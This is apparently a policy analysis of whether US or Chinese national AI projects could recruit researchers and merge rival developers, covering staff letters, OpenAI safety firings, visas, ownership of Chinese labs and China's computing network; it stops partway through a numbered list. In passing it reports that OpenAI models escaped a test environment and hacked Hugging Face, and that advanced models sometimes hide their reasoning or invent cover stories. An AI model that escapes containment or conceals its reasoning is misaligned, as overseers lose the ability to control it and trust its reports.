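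*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a saved copy of the first day's list, which has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total reached 1,324 within a week, according to Willison. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. Even so, 267 people on the first day's list signed anonymously, perhaps because they didn't feel safe putting their names to a statement their own bosses supported.

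The signers wanted the option to slow down, and outside help to do it, according to people who had spoken to them, cited in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Their statement didn't yet ask any company to slow down. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had frightened many people in the industry.

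The more than a thousand researchers who signed asked for an international effort to control the pace of AI development, and a national merger meant to beat China would increase the pressure they complained about. They do agree that competition between companies is dangerous and that the government should help, which was also one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for a merger. A national project might therefore recruit many of them if it could credibly promise to use its lead for caution. Without that promise, it might also lose people who currently have no objection to working with the government.

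### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the start of October: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine it (Forlini 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

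OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her the access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. It is unclear from the public evidence who is right.

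None of the three had refused to work, so the case is not direct evidence of whether researchers would join a national project. It does show that disputes over secrecy can force out people who want to stay. A national project would have far stricter rules than OpenAI does, and safety researchers who are used to discussing their findings with outside evaluators would either have to stop or work with cleared evaluators inside the project.

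### Employees who think the models are unsafe

More recent objections concern the central work of a national project, developing more powerful models. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In November, more than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

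The second group would presumably refuse to train a bigger model for the government too, and higher pay or a better contract wouldn't answer their objection. Nobody knows how many there are, since two dozen sources are not a survey and some of them don't work at either company. The less drastic idea under discussion, keeping the best models inside the laboratories, would fit a secret national project fairly well. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out its weakness to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

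### Can the government make them work?

Under present law, the US government can't conscript civilian researchers. The Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts, as Rozenshtein noted in an analysis of Title I. The power to draft men into the armed forces lapsed in 1973, and Congress would have to restore it. A draft would make researchers soldiers, but the army could still assign them to technical work. During the Second World War it drafted young engineers and technicians and posted many of them to Los Alamos. But men register for the draft only from 18 to 25, and few of the people who lead model training are that young.

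Congress could pass a law assigning civilians to jobs. President Roosevelt asked for one in 1944 and again in 1945, but Congress never passed it, even though the country was at war. Such a law would also face a challenge under the Thirteenth Amendment, which forbids "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime. In 1911 the Supreme Court struck down an Alabama law that in effect made it a crime to quit a job, but in 1918 it ruled that a military draft doesn't violate the amendment. Compulsory research would fall somewhere between these two cases. It might also fail in practice, because a resentful researcher can turn up every day without contributing any good ideas.

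Companies can't force people to stay either. American courts won't order an employee to perform a job, and California, where most of the laboratories are, makes non-compete clauses void. A researcher can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday, as long as they don't take trade secrets. If a merger absorbed every leading laboratory, researchers who refused to take part would have fewer competitors to join, though they could still go to start-ups, universities or foreign companies. British law gives employees less freedom to join a rival, and DeepMind has reportedly used non-compete clauses of up to a year in London.

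Shares give employees a stronger reason to stay. Companies usually transfer them gradually, or "vest" them, often over four years. Someone who leaves one year into a four-year, $8 million grant gives up $6 million. A merged project could keep people by giving them new shares on the old schedule, or lose them by cancelling it. Shares become less effective at keeping employees once a company is on the stock market, because employees can sell their vested shares and live on the proceeds.

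### Visas, clearances and the foreign-born

For foreign researchers, immigration law can matter more than any of this. A worker on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the United States. That gives the employer considerable power. A merger itself needn't end anyone's visa, though, since the acquiring company can usually take over the other's visa obligations.

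Security clearances are the harder problem. Only American citizens can normally hold one. The government can grant a non-citizen limited access in rare cases, but not to top secret material. Even for citizens, a top secret clearance took roughly eight months on average in early 2025, though agencies can grant temporary access sooner.

The laboratories don't publish how many of their researchers are non-citizens. The best-known estimate comes from MacroPolo, a research group that studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States, so nearly two thirds had earned it abroad. The share of laboratory staff who couldn't get a security clearance is probably well below two thirds, because many of these researchers have since become citizens and the sample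 includes universities, but it could still be large enough to cripple some teams. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 were still at one.

The Manhattan Project also had to decide whether to employ non-citizens, and it often took the risk. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. But Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British team, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. An AI project could limit non-citizens to unclassified experiments, but it would most want the best of them on the main training run.

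### How many refusals would hurt?

Most researchers would probably join a national project. Some would do so out of patriotism. In June 2025 four technology executives, including OpenAI's product chief and Meta's technology chief, accepted part-time commissions in the Army Reserve. A partnership like the one Harris and Harris proposed could also pay market salaries, whereas the ordinary federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000. And if the project had the largest clusters, researchers who wanted to work at the frontier would have nowhere better to go. The Manhattan Project finished the bomb after Joseph Rotblat left on moral grounds, and he is usually described as the only scientist who did so.

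The opposite argument is that a few people matter much more than the rest. If a project needs ten particular specialists, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. But a merged project should survive scattered refusals better than any of its members could alone, because it brings together several people who can do each job. With two candidates for every position, the chance of filling one is 99 percent, and the chance of filling all ten is about 90 percent.

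Researchers might, however, refuse in groups. In 2023 almost everyone at OpenAI signed a letter threatening to quit within a weekend, because each signature made the next one safer. The project could lose a whole team at once if a respected leader refused, or if researchers came to think it reckless. On this evidence, a voluntary project with clear limits on military use would probably get enough people, but one that began by seizing companies and removing their leaders might not.

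### When AI does the research

Refusing work gives researchers power only while laboratories need them. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, and one DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was making internal protest harder because companies expect to need fewer people.

AI has taken over engineering faster than it has taken over choosing what to study. Clark describes a test in which researchers from Princeton and other institutions gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade its attempts. Claude solved the engineering problems, but the authors rejected both of its papers for weak experiments and a lack of new ideas. Two papers are a small sample, and that model is no longer among the best. Mills mentions that an unreleased version of Claude has since produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematical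 proofs are easier to check than research plans, but it would be unwise to assume that the gap in creativity will last.

A government that held the weights of the best internal model would thus have a large part of the workforce. It could also have the model read the code, experiment records and messages that departing employees left behind, to recover some of what they knew. Leverage will probably remain only with the few staff who decide what to try and the few who can tell whether the AI's work is sound. Refusals by the second group could be especially dangerous. Mills's sources say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for it, so a project that replaced its doubters with AI would be relying on the systems those doubters had warned about.

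### Travel limits and quiet exits in China

Chinese officials have more ways to keep a researcher, although most of their recent measures control travel and not where people work.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Quitting** | Usually possible at once | 30 days' notice; longer restrictions for staff who handle state secrets |
| **Joining a competitor** | California bans non-compete clauses | Companies can forbid it for up to two years if they pay compensation |
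| **Leaving the country** | Generally free, though the government can revoke a passport on serious security grounds | Some leading AI staff need permission |
| **Compulsory civilian work** | No present law | Possible for defence support after a formal mobilisation |

Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before going abroad, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026). Beijing had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. New regulations that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people who endanger China's "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). They apply to citizens who have broken rules such as those on exporting technology, according to an earlier Newtalk report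 (2026).

By late September officials had told some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. Bloomberg's sources said this wasn't a blanket ban and the list would grow. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), officials had grown more worried after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later forced it to undo. Bloomberg's reporters thought the limits might backfire by pushing ambitious engineers to emigrate early in their careers, before anyone considered them important enough to stop.

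Inside China, researchers still change employers often. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, joined Xiaomi in 2025, and Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, resigned in March 2026. Chinese companies compete for such people much as American ones do. A national project could stop the poaching by putting everyone under one employer, or it could cause a rush of people trying to leave assignments they disliked. If officials classified the project's work as a state secret, leaving would be much harder, which might deter some people from joining.

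No Chinese equivalent of the Maven letter seems to have become public. Chinese programmers have protested together about working conditions, most famously in 2019 against a 72-hour working week, but not openly against work for the army or the state. Their silence is weak evidence that they are enthusiastic about such work. Liguori told the BBC that people at Google in London feared reprisals, and a researcher in Hangzhou would risk far more by signing a letter. Chinese researchers who object are more likely to plead illness, do mediocre work or move abroad while they still can, and a government would have trouble counting any of these actions as refusals.

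## DeepSeek and its rivals: how far Beijing can make private AI firms cooperate

Most of China's leading AI developers are private companies, and they compete with each other at least as hard as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. To merge them, Beijing would have to make rivals work together, which is harder than stopping their researchers from leaving the country. DeepSeek is a useful case because it began without state money and now has two of the big state-owned telecom companies among its investors.

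### From a hedge fund's side project to state money

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, the hedge fund he already ran. According to *Forged in a Knife Fight*, by the former CIA analyst Lin (2026), DeepSeek at first avoided all outside capital and state funding to protect its ambitions abroad. It therefore owed officials very little when its R1 model made it famous in January 2025. A month later, Liang had a prominent seat near Huawei's founder at Xi Jinping's meeting with private business leaders.

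DeepSeek's need for compute weakened its independence. By May 2026 it was trying to raise more than 50 billion yuan ($7.35 billion), and a state-backed chip investment fund was reportedly in talks to lead the deal (Cheng, 2026, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*). A Beijing researcher told Cheng that state investors increasingly offer computing power and data as well as money. Lin thought DeepSeek preferred such investors more because it was short of compute than because it wanted to please the government.

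The deal that closed in June looked rather different. It valued DeepSeek at more than $50 billion, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). Liang put in the controlling share himself, and the largest outside backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). State investors supplied only about 2 percent of the money.

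They supplied about 27 percent of the second round in October, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026), a summary of reporting by The Information. The round raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two investment banks with state owners. DeepSeek had doubled its target during the talks, partly because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive and partly to protect itself in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble.

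The new investors hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek through one partnership, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. State investors contributed 27 percent of the round, so their share of the company is roughly 0.27 × 17.3, or 4.7 percent. China Mobile, which contributed about 7.7 percent of the round, has an interest of about 1.3 percent.

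After failing to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, DeepSeek also optimised its V4 model to run on them. Its concern about Nvidia's prices suggests that it still wants Nvidia chips too.

### Who controls the leading developers

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) uses Chinese company filings to trace who owns five independent AI developers. Its figures date from 6 August, before DeepSeek's second funding round.

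| Developer | City | Who controls it | Government bodies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek** | Hangzhou | Liang Wenfeng, with 81.6% | 0.28% |
| **Moonshot** | Beijing | Yang Zhilin, with 51.8% | 18.1% |
| **StepFun** | Shanghai | Jiang Daxin, with 99% on a register that predates an April 2026 restructuring | Unknown; Shanghai state investors joined in January 2026 |
| **MiniMax** | Shanghai | Yan Junjie, with 22.7% of the shares but extra votes | None reported |
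| **Zhipu** | Beijing | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |

None of Moonshot's 13 direct shareholders is a government body, but WireScreen found 18 government bodies that hold stakes indirectly through funds and partnerships. They include the national pension fund (7.4 percent), Shenzhen's finance bureau (2.7 percent) and the city of Yangzhou (1 percent). Adding up these stakes makes the state look more united than it is, because the 18 bodies belong to different levels of government and a fund's manager normally casts its votes.

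Alibaba is listed and has no controlling shareholder, and a partnership of its senior managers nominates most of its directors. ByteDance is private and says that global investors own about 60 percent of it. Foreign investors in some developers own shares in a holding company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands. They probably couldn't prevent a merger that Beijing ordered, because the operating company inside China employs the staff and holds the licences.

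Tencent is the closest thing the industry has to a common owner, having invested in all five companies in the table. Alibaba has invested in three. But both make competing models, so Moonshot would have good reason not to show either how it trains Kimi. In DeepSeek's June round, the commercial investors reportedly accepted non-voting shares and agreed not to sell for five years.

A state investor can't use stakes of this size to order a merger. Under China's Company Law, a merger needs two thirds of the votes, and even blocking one takes more than a third. If Liang bought nothing in October, his stake fell from 81.6 to about 67.5 percent, still just over two thirds. His share of the votes is probably higher, since the June investors have no votes.

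Even a small stake can give officials inside knowledge of a company. In 2021 a state-owned fund bought 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. A director learns of plans early and can object to them, but the other two can outvote the fund's appointee. The national AI fund, which held 0.28 percent of DeepSeek, was the only outside investor with a vote in June. China Mobile has bought shares in both DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the compute it could offer them may give it more influence than its shares do.

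### Price cuts, poaching and provincial champions

Chinese commentators call the rivalry *neijuan*, or involution: competition so fierce that it destroys everyone's margins. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, and Baidu made two of its models free. Two years later, Lin writes, DeepSeek announced a permanent 75 percent price cut for V4-Pro.

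Chinese prices are low by American standards too. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though the two scored the same on one combined index of benchmarks, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026). Luong attributes the price gap partly to Chinese customers being less willing to pay for software.

Low prices haven't kept new competitors out. Osawa, in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, likened the Chinese market in October to one in which Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash were each building a large language model from scratch. Every new entrant needs experienced researchers, and the quickest way to get them is to hire from a rival. China's frontier AI companies are all within a two-hour flight of one another, and companies such as ByteDance and Tencent have offered researchers millions. DeepSeek wants to at least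 double the size of all its departments, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026).

The poaching might make a merger a little easier, because many of the people involved already know each other. WireScreen looked at a 2025 list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI and found that 16 had worked at Microsoft, most at its research laboratory in Beijing. But some people might have left their former colleagues on bad terms.

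Local governments add to the competition. Lin counts more than thirty provincial governments backing their own preferred AI companies, and notes that Anhui justifies the spending in its AI plan by pointing to competition with other regions. A merger would force officials to decide which city got the headquarters, jobs and tax revenue. Shanghai, for example, invested in StepFun and would have little reason to welcome a Hangzhou company absorbing it. But a few cities hold interests in companies based in other provinces, as Shenzhen and Yangzhou do in Moonshot, and could profit from a merger even if the headquarters went elsewhere.

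In 2025 Beijing began a campaign against involution, urging industries from electric cars to AI to compete on quality instead of price. Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China 2025 Year in Review* (2026) describes a revised competition law, in force since 15 October 2025, whose new offences include below-cost pricing on platforms. That rule mainly targets platforms that force merchants to sell at a loss, so it may not cover a developer that cuts its own prices. DeepSeek's 75 percent price cut came after the law took effect. The cut looks like a failure of the campaign, but Beijing may not have tried very hard to prevent it, because cheap models also help spread AI through the rest of the economy.

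### Why sharing methods would cost each firm money

Suppose most companies spend 1.00 yuan to process a million tokens, and one has a method that cuts this to 0.80. At a market price of 1.00, that company earns 0.20 and its rivals earn nothing. If it shares the method, they can all cut their prices to 0.80, and the company loses its profit. Getting an equally good method from a rival in return doesn't help much, because everyone's cost falls to 0.64, but a price war soon brings the price down to 0.64 too, and customers get the whole benefit.

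A full merger would avoid this problem, since one company with no competitors could keep the savings. Involution may therefore make Chinese companies less willing to share but the weaker ones more willing to sell.

Luong notes that American laboratories guard their training methods because their advantage depends on them. Chinese companies that publish their weights probably have even more reason to guard theirs. Anyone can copy the finished model, so a company like Moonshot has to stay ahead by making the next one sooner, and it would lose that lead if it handed over its training code and its records of failed experiments.

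The companies would also bring different liabilities. The United States put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, which restricts exports of American technology to the company. A partner not on the list might reasonably fear that a merger would extend the restrictions to its own business. Zhipu and MiniMax trade publicly in Hong Kong, and their shareholders would expect a fair price.

### What Beijing can stop

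Beijing has shown several times that it can stop a private company's plans quickly. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the $37 billion listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. Regulators later fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. They took much longer to turn Ant into the kind of company they wanted. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and the regulators effectively ended the overhaul with another fine that July, 32 months after the suspension.

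Beijing can also reverse a deal after it has closed, as the Manus case shows. Meta bought Manus, which makes AI agents, for more than $2 billion in December 2025. Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore, but a Chinese company had developed its product. Chinese authorities began investigating soon after the deal was announced (ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026)), and in April 2026 they ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Lin says China had never before used its security review of foreign investment against a completed acquisition.

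By 11 June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 11 August, about three and a half months after the order, Manus said it was becoming independent again. Some users lost data in the separation. *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) reported that the founding team was back in charge but the future shareholders were still uncertain. In October Manus raised $500 million (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*).

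That is fast for a deal involving two unwilling companies. But Meta had owned Manus for only a few months, and neither team had to teach the other anything to separate.

Officials also interfere with what the companies buy and sell. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, the Financial Times reported. Lin writes that Beijing now blocks the companies from buying advanced American chips they could otherwise buy legally, to steer them towards Huawei. In the summer of 2026 officials met leading technology companies to discuss limiting foreigners' access to China's best models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026)). If officials stopped companies from publishing weights, Chinese developers would lose a way of learning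 from each other, unless a private exchange replaced it.

The chip policy might unintentionally make it easier for companies to cooperate. Developers that all write software for Ascend chips could connect their clusters, or take over each other's code, more easily than developers that use several makers' chips, though the policy doesn't require them to do either.

### Party committees and competition law

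Chinese law requires companies to let Communist Party members organise inside them, and a workplace with three or more members normally forms a party organisation. In a state-owned company, the party committee considers major decisions before the board does, and the party effectively chooses the top managers. A private company's committee has no such legal power over business decisions, but it can pass on officials' wishes and report what staff are doing, which may be enough to get a chief executive's attention. Only seven of the 52 AI leaders on the 2025 list were party members, and one of them was a chief executive.

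Competition law gives Beijing more formal power. The Anti-Monopoly Law forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition, but it exempts those that improve technology or develop new products if consumers share the benefit and competition remains. The regulator can also approve an otherwise harmful merger if it is in the public interest. A full review takes up to 180 days, though officials can pause it while they wait for documents. The regulator could therefore approve a merger Beijing wanted under existing law, and the companies would have much less to fear from private lawsuits than American companies would.

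Officials have also used this law to keep companies apart. In July 2021 the regulator stopped Tencent from merging Huya and DouYu, China's two largest video game streaming sites, although Tencent had large stakes in both. Guidelines in place since December 2025 deal with mergers between companies that don't compete directly, such as a model developer and a chipmaker. Like the American exemptions, these rules can remove a legal obstacle but can't make companies want to cooperate.

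### When the state asked rivals to share

Beijing has tried to make technology companies pool data before. In 2018 the central bank sponsored a credit-scoring company called Baihang, in which an industry association held 36 percent and eight private companies, including affiliates of Ant and Tencent, held 8 percent each. The companies were supposed to contribute their customers' loan records. In September 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba's and Tencent's affiliates were refusing to hand theirs over, despite their stakes in Baihang.

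Ant became more cooperative after the state stopped its listing. In September 2021 its main consumer credit service said it would report loans to the central bank's database. Threats can therefore make a firm share information, at least when officials know exactly what they want. A loan record lists a borrower, an amount and a repayment date, and the central bank can check whether it has received the record. Officials would find it much harder to tell whether DeepSeek's engineers had left out their most important techniques when explaining how to train a model.

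In 2017 Beijing tried to organise AI companies directly through a "national team". That November the Ministry of Science and Technology assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, city-management systems to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and voice to iFlytek (South China Morning Post's *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent AI national team*). SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision. In August 2019 the ministry added ten more companies, including Huawei for basic hardware and software and Xiaomi for smart homes (Yicai Global's *Huawei, Xiaomi and Other Chinese Firms to Give Public Access*).

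Each company was to build an open platform that smaller businesses could use, and in principle the ministry wanted one for every subfield of AI (China Services Info's *AI development plan draws map for innovation*). The government also hoped this would make technical standards easier to agree on, according to DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance*. The companies could accept the plan fairly easily because each received an official title in an area where it was already strong, and none had to share secrets with a direct competitor.

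The division by field would not work for a frontier model, because the same model can write code, read medical scans and talk to customers, and all of these companies now want to build one. If the ministry tried again, it would have to name one leader and tell the others to help, or divide the work of making a single model, with one company perhaps preparing data and another running the main cluster. The 2017 programme is evidence that Beijing can assign roles, but it didn't test whether companies would accept lesser roles than their rivals.

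### Two mergers, one finished and one abandoned

The merger of the train makers CSR and CNR is the best precedent for how long it takes to combine two state-owned companies. Both were listed, with state majority owners. They suspended trading in their shares on 27 October 2014 and signed a merger agreement on 30 December. The state assets regulator approved the merger in principle in early March 2015 (China Daily's *Govt approves merger of China's top two train makers*, 2015), and the companies completed it on 8 June (CICC's *Merger of CSR and CNR successfully completed*, 2015).

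The legal merger took about seven and a half months, even though the State Council, China's cabinet, supported it. The companies still needed votes from several groups of shareholders and antitrust clearance at home and in other countries. Beijing could have waived some of these requirements in an emergency, but that would have been harder with private owners. Combining factories or engineering teams usually takes longer than the legal merger.

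Hygon and Sugon are closer to the AI industry. Hygon designs processors and AI accelerators, and Sugon builds servers and supercomputers, so together they could have sold complete computing systems made from Chinese parts. Both have ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Sugon already owned 27.96 percent of Hygon, according to Zhang (2025). In May 2025 they announced that Hygon would take over Sugon. The terms they published in June offered Sugon's shareholders 0.5525 Hygon shares for each Sugon share, which valued Sugon at 116 billion yuan ($16 billion).

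In December, Hygon and the server firm it had planned to acquire abandoned their merger. Hygon said the market had changed a lot and the merger was complicated, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Chip Heavyweight Abandons Acquisition of Server Firm* (2025). Caixin Global's *China’s Semiconductor M&A Spree Hits Snag on Valuation Clashes* (2025) describes it as one of several Chinese chip deals that collapsed when buyers and sellers disagreed about prices. A share exchange has to satisfy both companies' shareholders, which is difficult when a boom in chip shares keeps moving both share prices.

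The two companies had close ties, complementary products and a goal that matched national policy, but six and a half months of work produced no merger. This is limited evidence about Beijing's power, because no official is known to have ordered the merger. Hygon's general manager said the two could coordinate everything from chip design to computing services without merging, according to TrendForce's *China's US$16.4B Chip Megamerger Collapses* (2025). AI developers might prefer the same arrangement.

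### By order, or after the competition

There is a fairly strong case that Beijing could merge the companies by order. It can block their stock listings, restrict their access to chips, keep their founders in the country and approve any merger it likes, and Chinese courts are unlikely to stop it. After a formal mobilisation, it can also requisition civilian property under the National Defence Mobilisation Law. A founder who remembers Jack Ma's experience might well agree before officials had to use any of these powers. China also has a reason to try. Luong's figures for 2025 imply that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used only about a thirtieth of the compute that went into xAI's Grok 4, so pooling could help Chinese developers more than American ones.

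Lin thinks this picture exaggerates how much Beijing directs. In his account, companies and provinces compete in ways that no five-year plan foresaw, and the state mostly waits to see who wins, then draws the winners closer with capital, chips and political attention. DeepSeek's history fits this well, since state investors put substantial money into it only after it had become China's best-known developer. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, uses the phrase "managed pluralism", which also suggests a government that keeps several companies going and sets limits for them. The Singapore research school RSIS also sees a risk that state-driven growth will produce fragmentation and overcapacity.

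Both accounts can be right because they describe different situations. Lin explains what Beijing has done while competition was giving it several good models at little cost to the central government. Merging the companies would have meant relying on one team and losing the others' ideas. If Chinese leaders believed that a single huge training run would decide the race with the United States, they might order a merger anyway. Nobody knows how well such an order would work, because they have never tried to merge leading AI developers.

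Beijing could probably get rival firms to sign a merger agreement within weeks if it treated the matter as an emergency. It would have more trouble getting engineers who had been undercutting each other a month earlier to cooperate honestly, and the Baihang case suggests that companies can quietly resist such a request for years. Officials might do better to give one developer most of the new Ascend chips. The other companies would fall behind, and their researchers would have a reason to join the favoured one. But many of China's accelerators sit in data centres that provinces and telecom companies built for their own purposes, so Beijing would first have to get control of those.

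## China's national computing network: provincial data centres and state telecom carriers

Since 2022 Beijing has been trying to form one national computing network by connecting the data centres that provinces and telecom companies built. So far the network mostly counts machines and helps customers find available ones. It does not yet give the government the pooled compute a merged AI project would need, and most of China's best chips probably belong to private companies.

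### Eastern data, western compute

Beijing launched the Eastern Data, Western Compute programme in February 2022. The plan was for eight regional hubs containing ten large clusters of data centres (Hanso, 2025, *More Than Meets the AI*). Most of the demand comes from the east coast, where land and electricity are expensive, while the west has cool weather and plenty of wind and solar power. Four of the hubs are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. The other four are in Guangdong and around Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu-Chongqing.

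The drawback is that distance adds delay. Light needs about 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 km of fibre, and the equipment along the way adds more. The government set a limit of 20 milliseconds for 2025, but a project manager at a server company told Reuters that July that many western centres still exceeded it. By the end of the year, delays were below 20 milliseconds between the hubs and from every province to each hub, according to China Net's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026), a report on a press conference by the state planning agency. Such delays matter for financial services but hardly affect a company that trains a model on accelerators in a single place, so training is one of the better uses for a remote site.

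Some of the hubs grew fast. Qingyang, a city in Gansu, had no large server halls when Beijing chose it as a hub in 2021, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). By the end of 2025 it had more than 110 EFLOPS of computing capacity (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second), and the city expected to pass 200 by the end of 2026.

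### Why provinces built too much

Local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional targets for digitalisation and national performance indicators. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), said they often ignored whether the local grid could supply the power or whether anyone wanted the computing. Data centres are also a convenient way to meet growth targets, because servers are expensive and the money spent on them counts as local investment even if they stand idle. After the property market slumped, many cities had land that housing developers no longer wanted.

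Cities also pay to attract the industry. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year, including 50 million in vouchers for computing and 20 million in vouchers for AI models, and has a 3 billion yuan investment fund. It calls itself "China's cloud valley" and wants to become the world's "computing valley", 廉 (2026) reports. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, isn't in any of the eight hubs, but it offers subsidies for computing and electricity and has a 2 billion yuan fund, according to 张 and 徐 (2026). A customer who moves from Jiujiang to Hohhot for a voucher adds nothing to national demand, even if each city can justify its own subsidies.

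The project manager who spoke to Reuters said investors and local governments didn't look closely at the market because they expected state bodies and state-owned companies to buy the capacity. In the procurement documents that Reuters reviewed, state investment in these centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. By July 2025, the state had invested another 12.4 billion, most of it in Xinjiang, which isn't one of the hubs either.

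### From glut to shortage

By mid-2025 the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres. Four people told Reuters that customers were using only about 20 to 30 percent of the capacity. More than 100 projects had collapsed in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), was assessing data centres across the country. It had barred local governments from small computing projects and wanted new projects to show a purchase agreement and a minimum level of use.

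Officials also planned a state-run cloud service to sell surplus computing power. The industry ministry was working with the three state carriers on ways to connect the data centres. Chen Yili of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the ministry's think tank, told a conference that "everything will be handed over to our cloud", which would organise and schedule the work. According to Chen's slides, the target for connecting public computing power nationwide was 2028.

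A year later, demand had risen sharply. China's daily token use passed 140 trillion in March 2026, more than 1,000 times the level two years before, according to a July article in Guiyang Daily. National AI computing capacity reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September, 146 percent more than a year earlier, Guangming Daily's *算力网加速织密 新场景持续涌现* (2026) reported. In late October, builders at a site in Zhongwei, Ningxia, were preparing to work through the winter because orders had risen so much, according to CCTV's *算力网加速织就* (2026).

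China Securities Journal's *算力网建设序幕拉开* (2026), a set of articles on the network, reports that Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 percent in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, and missed the company's target because Tencent could not buy the GPUs it wanted. In the same newspaper, Xia Lixue, who runs the start-up Infinigence, said the average AI computing centre was still less than 60 percent busy. That is probably an improvement on 2025, but the 2025 figure comes from someone else, who may have measured something different. Xia also has a reason to emphasise the waste, because Infinigence sells software for using scattered chips.

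Chips can sit idle during a shortage because customers want particular chips. In *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem*, Guang Yang, an analyst at the research company Omdia, says the carriers' centres are less busy than competitors' Nvidia-based ones because customers need a lot of time to move their work from CUDA to Chinese systems. Rented machines can also sit idle. Fang Lei, who chairs the computing company DataCanvas, said that customers other than model developers rarely use more than 20 percent of the GPUs they rent. He compared them to someone who hires a car for a month and drives it for two or three days.

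### How the network handles a job

The network has one national node, along with regional nodes and nodes for particular industries. *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, the official scheme for building these nodes, describes most of the process:

1. **Registration.** The owner of a data centre registers with a node, which gives the capacity on offer a unique identifier. The national node records it too.
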